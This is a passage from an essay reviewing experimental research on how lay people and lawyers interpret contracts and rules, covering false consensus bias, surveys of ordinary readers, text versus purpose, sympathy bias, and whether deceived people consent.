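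Agreement varied widely between stories. Only 3% thought that cover for "storm damage" would pay for a fire that a man started by dropping a candle during a power cut caused by a storm. But in two groups of stories about identity theft, the answers were much the same in all three versions, even though the facts differed. Both policies defined their cover by what it excluded, and people find negative wording harder to process, so some participants may have lost track of what the clause said.

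### Whether the overestimate is a mistake

Even good reasoning would lead people to overestimate somewhat how many others agree with them, so the error need not be a sign of self-centredness. Suppose someone has to guess how many people share their answer to a question, and knows only their own answer. That answer is evidence, because a person picked at random is more likely to hold a common opinion than a rare one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989 in response to research on false consensus.

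Suppose that before answering a yes-or-no question, a person considers every split of opinion equally likely, from nobody saying yes to everybody saying yes. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The person then answers yes. If p is the share of people who would say yes, the chance that any one person says yes is also p, so the person should now weight each possible split in proportion to p. The average of p under that weighting is the integral of p² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or two-thirds. By symmetry, a person who says no should also expect two-thirds of people to agree.

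On a question that divides people evenly, everyone who reasons this way overestimates agreement by about 17 points. On a question where 90% say yes, the majority underestimate agreement with their answer by 23 points and the minority overestimate it by 57, for an average underestimate of 15. If the splits really are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, these errors cancel out across questions. The average share of people who agree with a respondent is then the integral of p² + (1 − p)² from 0 to 1, where p is the share who say yes. This equals two-thirds, the same as the respondents' estimate. So perfect reasoners would show no bias over all questions, but would look badly biased to an experimenter who asked only divisive ones.

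Solan and colleagues based all their stories on issues that had divided courts, but the people in the park had no way of knowing that. Lay people who answered yes or no guessed that between 60.5% and 67.4% would agree with them. Judges who answered yes or no guessed about 70%, whichever answer they gave, which is roughly what one would expect if they were reasoning mainly from their own opinion.

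Older evidence for the bias has the same weakness. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who preferred brown bread thought that 52% of students would choose brown, while those who preferred white thought that only 37% would. The gap is about 15 points, but two people who began with a uniform prior and gave opposite answers would differ by 33. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement later found that warning people about the bias did not reduce it. The bias may be stubborn, or people may have had no good reason to abandon a sensible inference.

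The two-thirds figure is only approximate because these participants could also answer "can't decide". A person who began by treating all three answers as equally likely should expect only half of people to agree with them, which would make the lay guesses 10 to 17 points too high. But few people would expect a third of the public to be undecided, so a fair benchmark probably lies between a half and two-thirds.

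A more serious difficulty is that people have more to go on than their own answer. After a lifetime of using English, they should have some idea of which uses of a word are doubtful. If they did, their guesses of how many others agree would be high for clear questions and close to half for divisive ones. In the experiment by Waldon and colleagues, people could tell the two apart only a little, since their guesses rose by about two points for every ten-point rise in actual agreement.

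On some stories where nearly everyone agreed, people slightly underestimated the agreement. The statistical argument also predicts an underestimate, but a much larger one. When 95% of people give the same answer, members of the majority with only their own answer to go on would guess 28 points too low. People apparently knew enough to guess higher on clear stories. That knowledge should also have reduced their average error on the controversial stories, but the error was still about as large as if they had only their own answers to go on. This suggests that their guesses were too high in general, though the comparison is rough because the controversial stories did not all divide people evenly. People with only their own answer to go on should also expect the same level of agreement whether they said yes or no, but people who said yes guessed about ten points higher than people who said no.

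### Agreement in real disputes

A fairer test would use questions that nobody had picked for being divisive. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, comes closer with 180 real American cases in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. In most of them, the judge relied on a linguistic canon, a rule of thumb about how language works, when another canon supported the opposite reading. In one Virginia case, a law forbade people to let any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, and the question was whether it also applied to turkeys. Under one canon, naming some things excludes others, which suggests that the law didn't apply. Under a competing canon, a list may merely give examples.

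Martínez put the disputes to 4,533 non-lawyers, whom a survey company had selected to resemble the American population, and to 2,373 lawyers. Each person read eight disputes, answered yes or no, and estimated what percentage of other participants would choose the same reading. The lawyers whose predictions were most accurate could win $500.

Many of the disputed texts were statutes, and others included wills and contracts. The comparison by document type groups contracts with wills as private documents, so it gives no separate figure for contracts. The type of document seems to have made little difference. On average, 76.5% of lawyers chose the more popular reading of a private document, compared with 77.5% for a public one such as a statute.

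Across all 180 disputes, an average of 74.7% of non-lawyers and 77.3% of lawyers chose the more popular reading. The two groups favoured the same reading in 146 disputes. Martínez takes the results as evidence that the language in such cases usually has a meaning that readers tend to agree on, contrary to the old complaint that canons of interpretation cancel each other out.

The average is less impressive than it sounds, because the more popular of two readings always has at least half the votes. If the share of people who said yes had been scattered evenly between 0 and 100%, the average majority would have been 75%. The actual majorities were spread fairly evenly. Among non-lawyers, the majority was below 60% in 18% of the disputes, in the sixties in 20%, in the seventies in 22%, in the eighties in 24%, and 90% or more in 16%. Only some of these texts were plain, although a judge had said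 that each of them was. People would presumably disagree more about texts that the judge admitted were ambiguous.

The even spread also makes these disputes a good test of false consensus bias, because it is close to what the uniform prior assumes. Someone who always guessed that two-thirds of people agreed with them would overestimate whenever fewer than two-thirds did. Given the sizes of the majorities, non-lawyers guessing this way would have overestimated about 40% to 45% of the time, but they actually did so 65% of the time. Lawyers guessing about other lawyers should have overestimated at most about 41% of the time, but did so 71% of the time. People therefore seem to overestimate agreement more often than the statistical argument can explain. These figures don't measure the size of the errors, however, so many small overestimates and a few large underestimates could still balance out.

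Still, assuming that others agree is a reasonable rule. In Martínez's study, non-lawyers correctly judged whether most others shared their reading 63% of the time. If they had always assumed that most people agreed with them, they would have been right about 75% of the time, because that is how often they were in the majority.

Lawyers made a different mistake about non-lawyers, underestimating how alike the two groups were. They correctly predicted whether most non-lawyers would share their reading only 56% of the time. The judges in the park experiment overestimated how many lay people agreed with them, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Lay people there had split almost evenly, so almost any guess above half would have been too high.

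Courts chose the reading that most non-lawyers preferred in 139 of the 180 cases. In the other 41, a judge declared the meaning plain when most non-lawyers read the text differently or were evenly divided. Judges agreed least with non-lawyers when they took a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things of the same kind as those listed. In those cases, only about 39% of non-lawyers' answers matched the court's reading.

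### What a judge could do about it

Even a judge who draws the correct statistical inference from their own reading will overestimate agreement about a clause that divides people, and those clauses are the ones likely to reach a court. The error may not reflect bias, but a party can still lose because of it. The same error may also help explain why people go to court at all. If each side thinks that about two-thirds of people would read the clause its way, neither has much reason to settle.

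Judges can also look for evidence in how other judges have read the same words. An Ohio court held in 1934 that an insurance clause is unquestionably ambiguous when courts in many places have reached conflicting conclusions about it. In a 1992 case about fumes from a leaking furnace, a federal appeals court applying Ohio law refused to follow that reasoning and judged for itself whether the language was clear. Solan and colleagues side with the older decision. They would also have appeal judges treat disagreement on their own panel as a sign of ambiguity, even if each judge feels certain. This seems right, because people in the experiments split evenly and both sides were confident. The approach is also easy to apply, though it only works for wording that several judges have already considered.

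Solan and colleagues also want insurers to bear more of the risk. An insurer knows from past lawsuits which unusual cases lead to disputes, whereas a customer has probably never considered whether sand can be pollution. They argue that an insurer that wants an exclusion to cover such cases should have to say so prominently, perhaps with examples.

### Asking the people who would sign

During argument in a case about a statute's wording, Chief Justice Roberts of the US Supreme Court suggested that the most useful way to find its ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. In 2017 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed something similar for contracts. *How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers would survey people like those the contract binds, such as ordinary consumers for a phone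 contract or merchants for a deal between merchants. If one reading won a large enough majority, the court would adopt it. Otherwise the term would be ambiguous, and the party who has to prove a particular meaning would lose.

One of their test cases involved Rebecca Moore, whose neighbours paid her to look after their son at her house. The boy was hurt in an accident while she was making a meal for him and her own child, and his parents sued her. Her home insurance excluded injuries arising from "business pursuits", except for activities "ordinarily incident to nonbusiness pursuits". Looking after a neighbour's child for money is arguably a business, but Moore was also cooking for her own child, which is not. The trial court ruled for the insurer, State Farm, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

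When the researchers showed people the clause, 47% thought the policy did not cover the accident and 34% thought it did. Ben-Shahar and colleagues suggest that this lead may be too small to override the rule that unclear terms count against their drafter, in which case State Farm deserved to lose. Other participants saw a shorter clause that simply excluded injuries arising from the homeowner's business pursuits, and 58% of them thought Moore had no cover, while 28% thought she did. The researchers conclude that State Farm might have won if it had tested its wording in advance and chosen the simpler version. But the shorter clause also gives customers less insurance, because it leaves out the exception on which Moore's case depended.

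In another test case, a plane flying from New York to Puerto Rico crashed in international waters, and its insurance applied only to losses within the United States and its territories, Canada or Mexico. The trial court held that the policy did not cover the crash, but the appeal court disagreed. Of 1,000 people surveyed, 51% thought that the crash was probably or definitely not covered, and 26% thought that it probably or definitely was. Ben-Shahar and colleagues call the insurer's reading a clear winner. Yet 51% is barely a majority, and only four points more than the insurer's share in Moore's case. The insurer's lead was larger, though, at 25 points compared with 13. Statistical tests can't determine how large a majority or lead should be enough, because that depends on how much protection the law is meant to give the side that didn't write the contract.

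Hoffman doubts that courts will take up the idea, because surveys cost a lot and their results are uncertain. Supporters can reply that American courts already rely on surveys in trademark and advertising disputes. One court ordered a new trial in a $54 million case because the survey evidence was deeply flawed, which shows both how seriously courts take surveys and how expensive a bad one can be. A survey wouldn't be worth commissioning over Dana's $300. But if a chain of gyms uses the same form for all its members, one survey could settle the meaning for everyone who signed it, and a survey done before the form was used might prevent the dispute.

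Hoffman also objects that people in a survey see a snippet of text without the transaction it belongs to, so any disagreement among them is hard to interpret. The proposal handles disagreement by treating the lack of a clear majority as proof of ambiguity, but the missing context is harder to address. Researchers can recruit people similar to the real customers and randomly vary the wording to see what changes the answers, but those people will still be reading a clause that real customers mostly skip.

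One judge found that Yahoo's email privacy policy told users that the company scanned their emails to choose advertisements, but that Gmail's did not. In an experiment, survey participants who read extracts from the two policies saw no significant difference, and large majorities thought that both disclosed the practice. Ben-Shahar and colleagues conclude that the two policies were equally clear. But the Gmail extract said only that the provider could review, filter or remove content, and did not mention advertising. Participants may have been reporting what they already believed about free email, in which case the survey measured their expectations rather than the meaning of the words.

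Hoffman also worries that a survey merges the usual two steps of interpretation into one, so the parties cannot present evidence of what they said to each other or what the drafter had in mind. That does little harm with a mass-market form that nobody negotiated, but it would be a loss where such evidence exists.

Courts may be able to use surveys as evidence under section 4(d) of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, the rule about consumers' reasonable expectations. Ben-Shahar helped draft the Restatement as one of its reporters. Under the section's comments, courts should consider all the circumstances, including what the business told the customer and the usual purpose of such a deal. The email survey may have measured people's expectations, but this is less of a problem if expectations are what matter.

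Section 4(d) does not require a survey, and it offers no new way to decide whether a term is ambiguous. Hoffman suggests that courts could apply the test of expectations to that question as well, by asking whether enough consumers would see more than one meaning. Without such a method, Hoffman fears, judges will fall back on their own sense of what is right, and few courts will adopt section 4(d), just as few outside insurance law adopted its predecessor, section 211 of the 1981 Restatement. Hoffman also warns consumer advocates that the section will not always favour consumers. In the survey about the plane crash, almost twice as many people read the policy the insurer's way as the policyholder's.

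## Wording against intention and purpose

The survey about Rebecca Moore's home insurance gave people little more than a clause and asked what it meant. The parties to a contract often know more. Suppose Ines rents a flat from Marta under a lease that reads, "The tenant shall not keep a bicycle in the hallway." Before signing, they agreed orally that this would cover electric scooters too, but neither thought to change the wording. Ines then parks a scooter in the hallway. Under the Restatement she has probably broken the lease, because a meaning that both parties shared governs. A judge who considers only the lease's wording would probably find that she hasn't.

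Experiments that ask lay people to make this choice are hard to find, and there may be none. A good one would randomly vary whether the conversation took place and whether the lease mentioned scooters. Most of the closest evidence is about laws and house rules rather than agreements, and it compares a rule's wording with its purpose, not its makers' intention. The purpose is the reason for having the rule, while the intention is what its makers meant the words to cover. For example, the purpose of Marta and Ines's clause might have been to let people get out in a fire, whatever they meant "bicycle" to include.

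### A promise that a company never kept

The closest experiment on a contract is Schmedemann's *Beyond Words* (2003), which asked 167 people to imagine that a company had just fired an employee for poor performance. A company document stated that anyone fired for poor performance could hear the reasons and give their side to management, but the employee never got that chance.

The document's wording stayed the same, but the circumstances varied. The company had either nearly always or never given fired employees this discussion. Co-workers had told the employee either that the company had to keep the promises in the document or that it could ignore them. The employee had first read the document either at the job interview, or a year before being fired, or after being fired. Every participant read all twelve combinations of these details and answered each one twice, first assuming that the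 document was an employee handbook and then that it was an agreement with a union.

Of the participants, 89 were graduate students in law or business who had not yet studied the topic and who took the employee's side. The rest were human resources managers and lawyers. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the company had breached its legal contract. When the document was a handbook, the average ratings were:

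| Who answered | Company nearly always held the discussion | Company never held it |
|---|---|---|
| Students, as the employee | 4.84 | 4.36 |
| Human resources managers | 5.31 | 4.47 |
| Lawyers for the employee | 4.78 | 4.07 |
| Lawyers for the company | 4.98 | 4.08 |

Every group was less inclined to find a breach when the company had never kept the promise, so people did not judge by the wording alone. But even then the averages stayed slightly above the midpoint, which suggests that the wording still influenced their judgments. The kind of document mattered more to the students than the company's habits did. Their average rose from 4.60 for a handbook to 5.70 for a union agreement, although the words were identical.

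The co-workers' opinions made almost no difference to the students. Schmedemann sees this as weak support for the objective theory, since co-workers are reasonable people in much the same position as the employee. But it doesn't seem a very good test of that theory, because someone who says that a company can ignore its promises may understand the promises and just think that nobody will enforce them.

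A company's habits are also an imperfect measure of what both sides intended. The employee may not have known about them, and a company that never keeps a promise may be breaking it every time. Because all participants read all twelve scenarios, some may have noticed what changed between them and adjusted their answers to match.

### Separating text from purpose

To find out whether people judge by wording or by purpose, researchers need cases in which the two conflict. Suppose everyone knows that the bicycle clause is there to keep the hallway clear in case of fire. An experimenter could write four stories about Ines:

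| | The way out is blocked | The way out is clear |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bicycle | She leans her bicycle across the hallway | She hangs her bicycle from the ceiling, well above head height |
| It is not a bicycle | She leaves a wardrobe in the hallway | She hangs a picture on the wall |

This is called a two-by-two design because it separately varies whether Ines violates the text and whether she violates the purpose. Hardly anyone will disagree about the bicycle across the hallway, which violates both, or the picture, which violates neither. People who go by the text should say that Ines broke the lease with the hanging bicycle, which violates only the text, but not with the wardrobe, which violates only the purpose. People who go by the purpose should say the opposite.

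Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, used this design to study a disagreement between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. In 1958 Hart argued that a rule against vehicles in a park plainly applies to an ordinary car, and that we can see this without any moral reasoning. Fuller replied by asking whether the rule would stop local patriots from putting a wartime truck on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought it obviously wouldn't, and concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose.

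In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases about four rules, including the park rule and a ban on shoes in someone's house. The shoe ban was meant to keep the floor clean, so a guest in brand-new shoes would break only its wording, and a barefoot guest with muddy feet would defeat only its purpose. Participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling an act a violation when it broke only the wording, and a 22% chance when it defeated only the purpose. The wording therefore mattered more, but many people still excused an act that broke only the wording.

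People may also consider things that are neither in a rule's text nor part of its stated purpose. In another experiment, participants read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Of those who read about a quiet dog in a handbag, 90% said that its owner broke the rule, while 48% of those who read about a guide dog said the same, even though participants thought the two dogs about equally unlikely to bother anyone. Presumably they made an exception for the guide dog because its owner needed it.

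The preference for text disappeared when Struchiner and colleagues asked people only about the rule. In a further experiment with 364 people, some were asked only whether the rule had been broken, for example whether Tim had broken the "No Shoes" rule. Others were also asked whether he was morally to blame. On a seven-point scale, people who were not asked about blame gave nearly the same average rating to acts that broke only the words (3.46) and acts that defeated only the purpose (3.54). People who were asked about blame rated them 4.58 and 3.45 on average.

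People who are asked only one question probably use it to express their whole opinion. If they think Tim did nothing wrong, they may say that he didn't break the rule. Once they can say separately that he is blameless, they are freer to admit that he broke the rule by wearing shoes in the house. By the same reasoning, people who could separately blame the guest with muddy feet should have become less likely to say that he broke the rule, but that rating hardly changed.

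Struchiner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results. People's idea of a rule may include both its text and its moral purpose, or it may include only the text, with moral feelings sometimes interfering when people apply it. If the second explanation is right, people who excuse harmless violations are making a mistake that they would correct on reflection. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

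Purpose also seems to matter more when the wording is unclear. Suppose a law forbids sending text messages while driving, and Felipe causes an accident while dictating one to his phone. Struchiner and colleagues wrote 24 borderline stories like this and asked separate groups whether the person had broken the rule, had done what its text described, or deserved blame. Across the stories, judgments about whether the rule was broken correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with judgments about the text (0.55). In a story about a ban on objects at a fair, people mostly agreed that the act fitted the words (5.79 out of seven), but nobody blamed the person, and the average rating for breaking the rule was only 1.82.

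Most of the participants were Brazilians who heard about the studies through social media. Many were legally trained, and in the experiment about blame, only 125 of the 364 participants said they had no legal training. The results were similar when the researchers took training into account, but they come from fewer lay people than the total number of participants suggests.

### Why people turn to the words

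A later, larger project by Hannikainen, Tobia and their collaborators recruited over 5,000 participants in 15 countries, according to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023). In one story, a law meant to prevent accidents punished any driver whose breath test detected alcohol. A driver who had used mouthwash containing alcohol violated only the law's text, while one who had taken ecstasy violated only its purpose. Both text and purpose affected participants' judgments, whatever their nationality.

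The researchers also found that people relied more on the text when they were encouraged to coordinate with others or had legal expertise. Tobia suggests that people with different points of view can agree more easily on what a text says than on what its purpose requires.

The bicycle clause shows how this might work. Suppose Marta owns a large building and employs three caretakers, who want to treat all the tenants alike. They will nearly always agree on whether an object is a bicycle, but they may disagree on whether it would get in the way during a fire, because that depends on how wide the hallway needs to be. A caretaker who wants to match the others should therefore follow the clause's wording, even if she thinks Ines's hanging bicycle is harmless.

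People can coordinate by relying on the wording only when the words are clear. The people in the park who disagreed about whether bacteria in sand were "pollution" could not have used that word to coordinate.

People seem to favour the text in the breath-test case even without any encouragement to coordinate. In *Purposes in Law and in Life*, de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment with much the same story. Most participants went by the text, but purpose also had a clear effect, including on people with legal training. Lawyers may therefore give wording more weight than lay people do, but still consider purpose.

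### Which meaning, and whose purpose

Someone who follows the wording of a text still has to decide what the words mean. Judges usually presume that a word in a law has its ordinary meaning, partly because this seems fair to ordinary readers. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested whether ordinary readers presume the same, using five studies with 4,365 people. They found that readers pay close attention to the kind of document they are reading, and regularly take terms in a law to have technical legal meanings.

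The studies were about laws, but people could easily read contracts the same way, since they expect contracts to be full of jargon. They might then believe that the wording settles a dispute without knowing what the wording means. For example, Ines might assume that lawyers have a special definition of the word "keep" in her lease.

Readers also understand more than a sentence literally states. If a law punishes anyone who "uses a firearm in a violent crime", most people will take it to mean using the gun to commit the crime. The literal wording would also cover a robber who used a gun for something else during the robbery. Some legal philosophers think laws leave little room for such implied meanings, because legislators choose their words carefully.

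In *When Lawyers Are More Logical Than Ordinary Speakers*, Domaneschi, Poggi and Marocchini (2022) asked 243 Italian speakers, 137 of them with law degrees, to rate either an implied or a literal reading of twelve sentences presented as parts of laws and twelve presented as everyday conversation. People without law degrees relied on implied meanings in both kinds of sentence. The law graduates were just as willing to do so with the legal sentences but were more cautious with the everyday ones. The researchers had not expected this difference on everyday sentences, and the experiment was a pilot, so that result needs repeating.

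The more useful finding for contracts is that people without legal training read implied meanings into legal sentences, so they can go by the wording without taking it literally. Most readers of Ines's lease would probably think she cannot let a friend keep a bicycle in the hallway either, although the clause mentions only the tenant.

Purpose can be just as hard to determine. Some legal scholars define a rule's purpose as what its makers originally intended, and others as the goal that would best justify it. It could also be the goal the rule serves in current practice. For example, Marta may have added the bicycle clause because of fires but now use it only to protect the wallpaper.

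In four experiments with lay people and lawyers, de Almeida and colleagues found that current practice most influenced what people took a rule's purpose to be. People seem to think about physical objects the same way. If someone buys a jar for jam but has long used it for pens, it is natural to say the jar is for pens.

This may help explain why a company's habits affected judgments about the fired employee. But it could be unfair if one party to a contract could change a term's purpose just by using it differently. The law offers some protection against this. Schmedemann explains that the Restatement gives great weight to how the parties have carried out a contract only if one side performed repeatedly and the other knew about it, had a chance to object and went along with it. The fired employee had not gone along with anything, but the company's treatment of other people affected the ratings.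 Lay people may therefore give one side's habits more weight than the law does.

### How the question changes the answer

People may also be influenced by the result they want when they interpret a rule. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) gave ambiguous laws to more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. One case involved a drug dealer who offered to trade his gun for cocaine. A federal law imposed a longer sentence on anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence, and the question was whether this counted. The Supreme Court had decided by six votes to three that it did.

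The students first said which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy. They then had to set that preference aside and interpret the law. Some were asked which reading best fitted its ordinary meaning, some which best fitted what its drafters intended, and some which ordinary readers of English would choose. The students tended to favour the reading that led to the outcome they wanted, though this tendency was weaker among those asked about ordinary readers.

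The students also tended to predict that courts would do what they themselves preferred. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest this helps explain why people fail to settle lawsuits. The tendency would add to false consensus bias, since each side would expect both the public and the judge to agree with it.

Because the researchers did not assign the preferences at random, students' interpretations of the law may partly have influenced their preferences. A student who thought the law clearly covered the trade might have thought it right to punish the dealer for that reason. Stating a preference first could also have encouraged students to interpret the law to match it.

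Katz avoids this problem in *Reducing Sympathy Bias* by varying how sympathetic the person in the story is. In one example, someone leaves plastic dispensers of drinking water outdoors, and participants must decide whether this is "littering" under a law's definition. Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers, which makes no difference to whether the dispensers are litter. Katz also randomly assigned participants to focus on the plain meaning of the text, on how its drafter would have wanted it interpreted, or on the most reasonable policy.

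The 300 lay participants favoured the more sympathetic person in all four of Katz's stories. The 339 legal practitioners did so in two, and sympathy affected their decisions even when they did not mention it in their written reasons. In both groups, sympathy had less influence on people who focused on plain meaning than on people who focused on intention or policy.

Katz tested whether the effect arose because the text gives a clearer or more predictable answer, and found that neither explained it. The lack of evidence about the drafter's intentions or the policy behind the law may have mattered. Participants had to guess, and it is easy to guess that a drafter would have wanted to spare the hikers. In a contract dispute, emails between the parties might leave less room for guessing.

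The two studies differ on how far attention to the text protects against bias. Farnsworth and colleagues found that preferences influenced how people read a law's ordinary meaning as well as what they thought its drafters intended, and that asking about other readers reduced this bias most. Katz found that focusing on plain meaning was enough to reduce bias. The results could differ because of the participants, the laws, or the difference between preferring a policy and sympathising with a person.

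A contract experiment could get different results depending on whether researchers ask if Ines broke the lease, what she and Marta meant, or how most tenants would understand the clause. The question's wording may be why the people in the park did not seem to care whether their answer helped the insurance company. Solan and colleagues had asked them whether "pollution" caused Derek's illness, not whether the insurer should pay.

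### Are consumers textualists?

Hoffman concludes from the research on contracts that consumers are "generally textualist" and prefer text to context. But most of the support for this is that people expect companies to be able to enforce fine print as written. Hoffman acknowledges that this is weak evidence of how people would read an unclear term.

Dana could easily have this expectation without being a textualist. She might think that signing the form binds her to the cancellation clause, but still read "the first year of membership" as her first year ever at the gym. She might even base that reading on context, such as her two earlier years as a member. Hoffman also warns that research on how people interpret laws may not apply to contracts.

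The claim seems most plausible for terms whose wording is clear but conflicts with their purpose. In the experiments on rules, people usually gave more weight to the wording in such cases, although this depended on what else they were asked. The claim has much less support for unclear terms. Lay people split almost evenly over "pollution" and "earth movement", and in the borderline stories about rules, blame affected people's judgments about as much as the text did.

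People's experience may also affect how literally they read contracts. Hoffman, Wilkinson-Ryan and Campbell suggest that people take terms and conditions literally because the companies they deal with usually apply them that way. Someone who works in the gig economy may learn that terms like Uber's can't always be taken quite literally. If so, the same person could read a phone contract literally but not the terms of a driving job.

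Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read but Not Understood?*, tested how consumers use the wording of a real contract. They asked 2,440 American homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover various losses. Some saw the relevant part of the most common standard policy, and the others answered without it. The researchers chose seven stories in which the policy clearly settled whether the loss was covered.

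Seeing the policy made people more accurate in three stories and less accurate in three, and had no real effect in the seventh. The largest gain was in a story about an earthquake, where the share who correctly said that the policy did not cover the loss rose from 39% to 72%. The largest drop was in a story about a fire caused by a faulty electrical switch, which the owner had seen spark and had stopped using. The policy covered the fire, but only 21% of those who had seen the wording said so, compared with 53% of those who had not.

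The policy excluded losses from "neglect", which it defined as failing to take reasonable steps to save property during or after a loss. That definition did not cover leaving a sparking switch in place, though doing so seems neglectful in the ordinary sense. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that many people stopped reading, or stopped reading carefully, once they thought they had the answer, but cannot tell which. People who had seen policy wording were more confident in their answers.

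The wording changed these homeowners' answers in six of the seven stories, so they paid attention to the words, as textualists do. But a textualist judge would have read the definition and found that the policy covered the fire. The result also complicates the finding that readers give legal terms technical meanings, because the technical meaning was printed in the policy and many people apparently still used the everyday one.

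### From rules to agreements

The experiments on rules are probably most relevant to standard forms, which one side writes and many people must follow, much as a householder makes a rule about shoes for every guest. A gym with thousands of members also has a reason to go by the words, because its staff need to apply the same terms in the same way. The effects of sympathy and question wording should carry over too, since they don't depend on whether the text is a law or a contract. Some caution is still needed, because a later look at the borderline stories by Struchiner and colleagues suggested that people may treat legal rules differently from other rules.

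The findings about purpose are harder to apply to contracts. The rules in these experiments usually had one purpose that almost anyone would support, such as clean floors or safe roads, but the two sides to a contract often want opposite things. An insurer excludes pollution to pay out less, while the customer buys insurance to be paid. Anyone interpreting the exclusion by its purpose must first decide whose purpose counts. The bicycle clause is an unusually easy case, because a clear way out in a fire is good for both Marta and Ines.

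People may also be less willing to extend a contract beyond its words than to extend a law. Ines's wardrobe is at least as dangerous as a bicycle, but she agreed only to a clause about bicycles, and Marta could have asked for a broader one. A driver on ecstasy can't object that he never agreed to stay sober, because the law applies to him whether or not he agreed to it.

People may also have a reason to care less about wording when an agreement is negotiated. A driver has never met the legislators and has little to go on except the law's text and apparent purpose. Marta and Ines talked, so they can coordinate on what they both meant. And since people often feel bound by unwritten promises, they may well think Ines should keep her word about the scooter.

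Or they may think the lease replaced the conversation once she signed it. Experiments in which fine print contradicts a salesperson's assurance address a similar question but cannot settle this one. Marta and Ines both meant the clause to cover scooters, whereas a salesperson who lies about a fee does not share the customer's understanding of the deal.

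## Whether a deceived person has consented

Mr and Mrs Jones want to buy a house and ask the owner whether it has termites. The owner knows that it has a serious infestation and that they won't buy it if he admits this, so he tells them it has no termites. They sign a contract to buy the house for $300,000. The question is whether the Joneses consented to the contract, whose meaning nobody disputes.

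Most lawyers and philosophers would say that the deceived person did not consent, because the lie concerned something that mattered to their decision. Most lay people who read this story said that the person did consent. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), found similar answers to many other stories about lies.

### Why a lie is supposed to undo consent

The usual argument that deception undermines consent appeals to autonomy, a person's ability to live by their own values. Consent matters because it lets people decide what happens to their bodies and property. People who believe a lie about what they are agreeing to can't tell whether they want it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on their eggs, thinking it is salt. That person chose to season the eggs but not to eat poison. Richard Posner also made an economic argument, that a liar can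 avoid lying with less effort and expense than everyone else would need to check for lies.

Some philosophers apply this view very strictly. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex even with an everyday lie, such as one about liking pets, because people are entitled to decide for themselves which facts matter. A few reject the view altogether. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* sets out a "Revisionary View", on which neither false beliefs nor ignorance makes a person's decisions less autonomous.

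American courts often say that fraud destroys consent, but they don't always apply the principle. In 1888 a New York court held that John De Leon had kidnapped a young woman by promising her a job as a governess in Panama, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Two years later, another New York court considered the case of a young man who had sailed to Mexico for a railway job. He expected 35 American dollars a month, but the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

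Sommers presents these as similar cases with opposite results, but De Leon lied about what the work was, while the railway recruiter lied about what it paid. Lawyers sometimes make a similar distinction between "fraud in the factum" and "fraud in the inducement". The plainer terms are essential deception, which is a lie about what the thing or act is, and material deception, which is a lie about a feature that matters to the person's decision but doesn't change what the thing or act is. Many legal scholars think the distinction is arbitrary, but lay people seem to rely on it.

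### The bicycle and the reward points

Sommers tested the distinction with a story about Steve, who will earn a free trip to Europe if he spends $1,000 on qualifying purchases at a shop. He has nearly reached the total, so he orders a $50 toy, which he plans to give to charity. In one version, the salesperson tells him the purchase will count toward the total, but weekend purchases don't. In the other, the salesperson tells him he is ordering a bicycle, but a camera arrives. In both versions, Steve discovers the lie when he looks back at the contract he signed.

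Each participant read one version. They rated how far they agreed that "there was consent in this situation" and guessed how much the subject of the lie mattered to Steve. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a paper that repeats the experiment with language models, gives these averages for the human participants:

| What the salesperson lied about | How much it mattered to Steve (1 to 7) | Whether there was consent (1 to 7) |
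|---|---|---|
| Whether the purchase earned points | 6.31 | 4.72 |
| Whether the toy was a bicycle or a camera | 5.46 | 3.68 |

The lie about the points left more consent, although it should have left less if lies undermine consent by mattering to the person who hears them.

The experiment had 604 participants, divided among this story and two others, so about 100 read each version. In one of the other stories, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. The professor either examines his ears after promising to examine his abdomen, or lies that the students will learn something new. In the third story, a tattooist deceives Amber either about whether her tattoo is in Japanese or Chinese, or about where on the body a tattoo would offend her clients. Participants thought the material lie mattered more in every story, and overall they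 saw more consent after it. The difference in consent did not vary reliably between stories.

One of the averages for Steve is a little above the middle of the scale and the other a little below, so neither shows a strong opinion. Participants also thought the choice of toy mattered quite a lot to Steve, even though he was giving it away. A customer who expects a bicycle and gets a camera may seem to have a complaint about delivery, so some people may have been reacting to that rather than to a lack of consent. This objection doesn't apply to Brett, who wasn't buying anything.

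### Surgery, searches and other settings

Sommers tested whether the pattern was general by asking separate groups to rate, from 0 to 100, how fully a person who had been lied to had consented. In every story, the person would have refused if they had known the truth.

| The lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A homeowner tells buyers that there are no termites | 48 | 73 |
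| A surgeon tells Marvin that his insurance will cover an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| A researcher says that a brain scan will help to cure Alzheimer's disease, when the study is about sex differences in mathematics | 51 | 73 |
| Police say they are looking for drugs, when they are looking for guns | 58 | 82 |
| A man tells a woman who won't sleep with married men that he is single | 100 | 77 |

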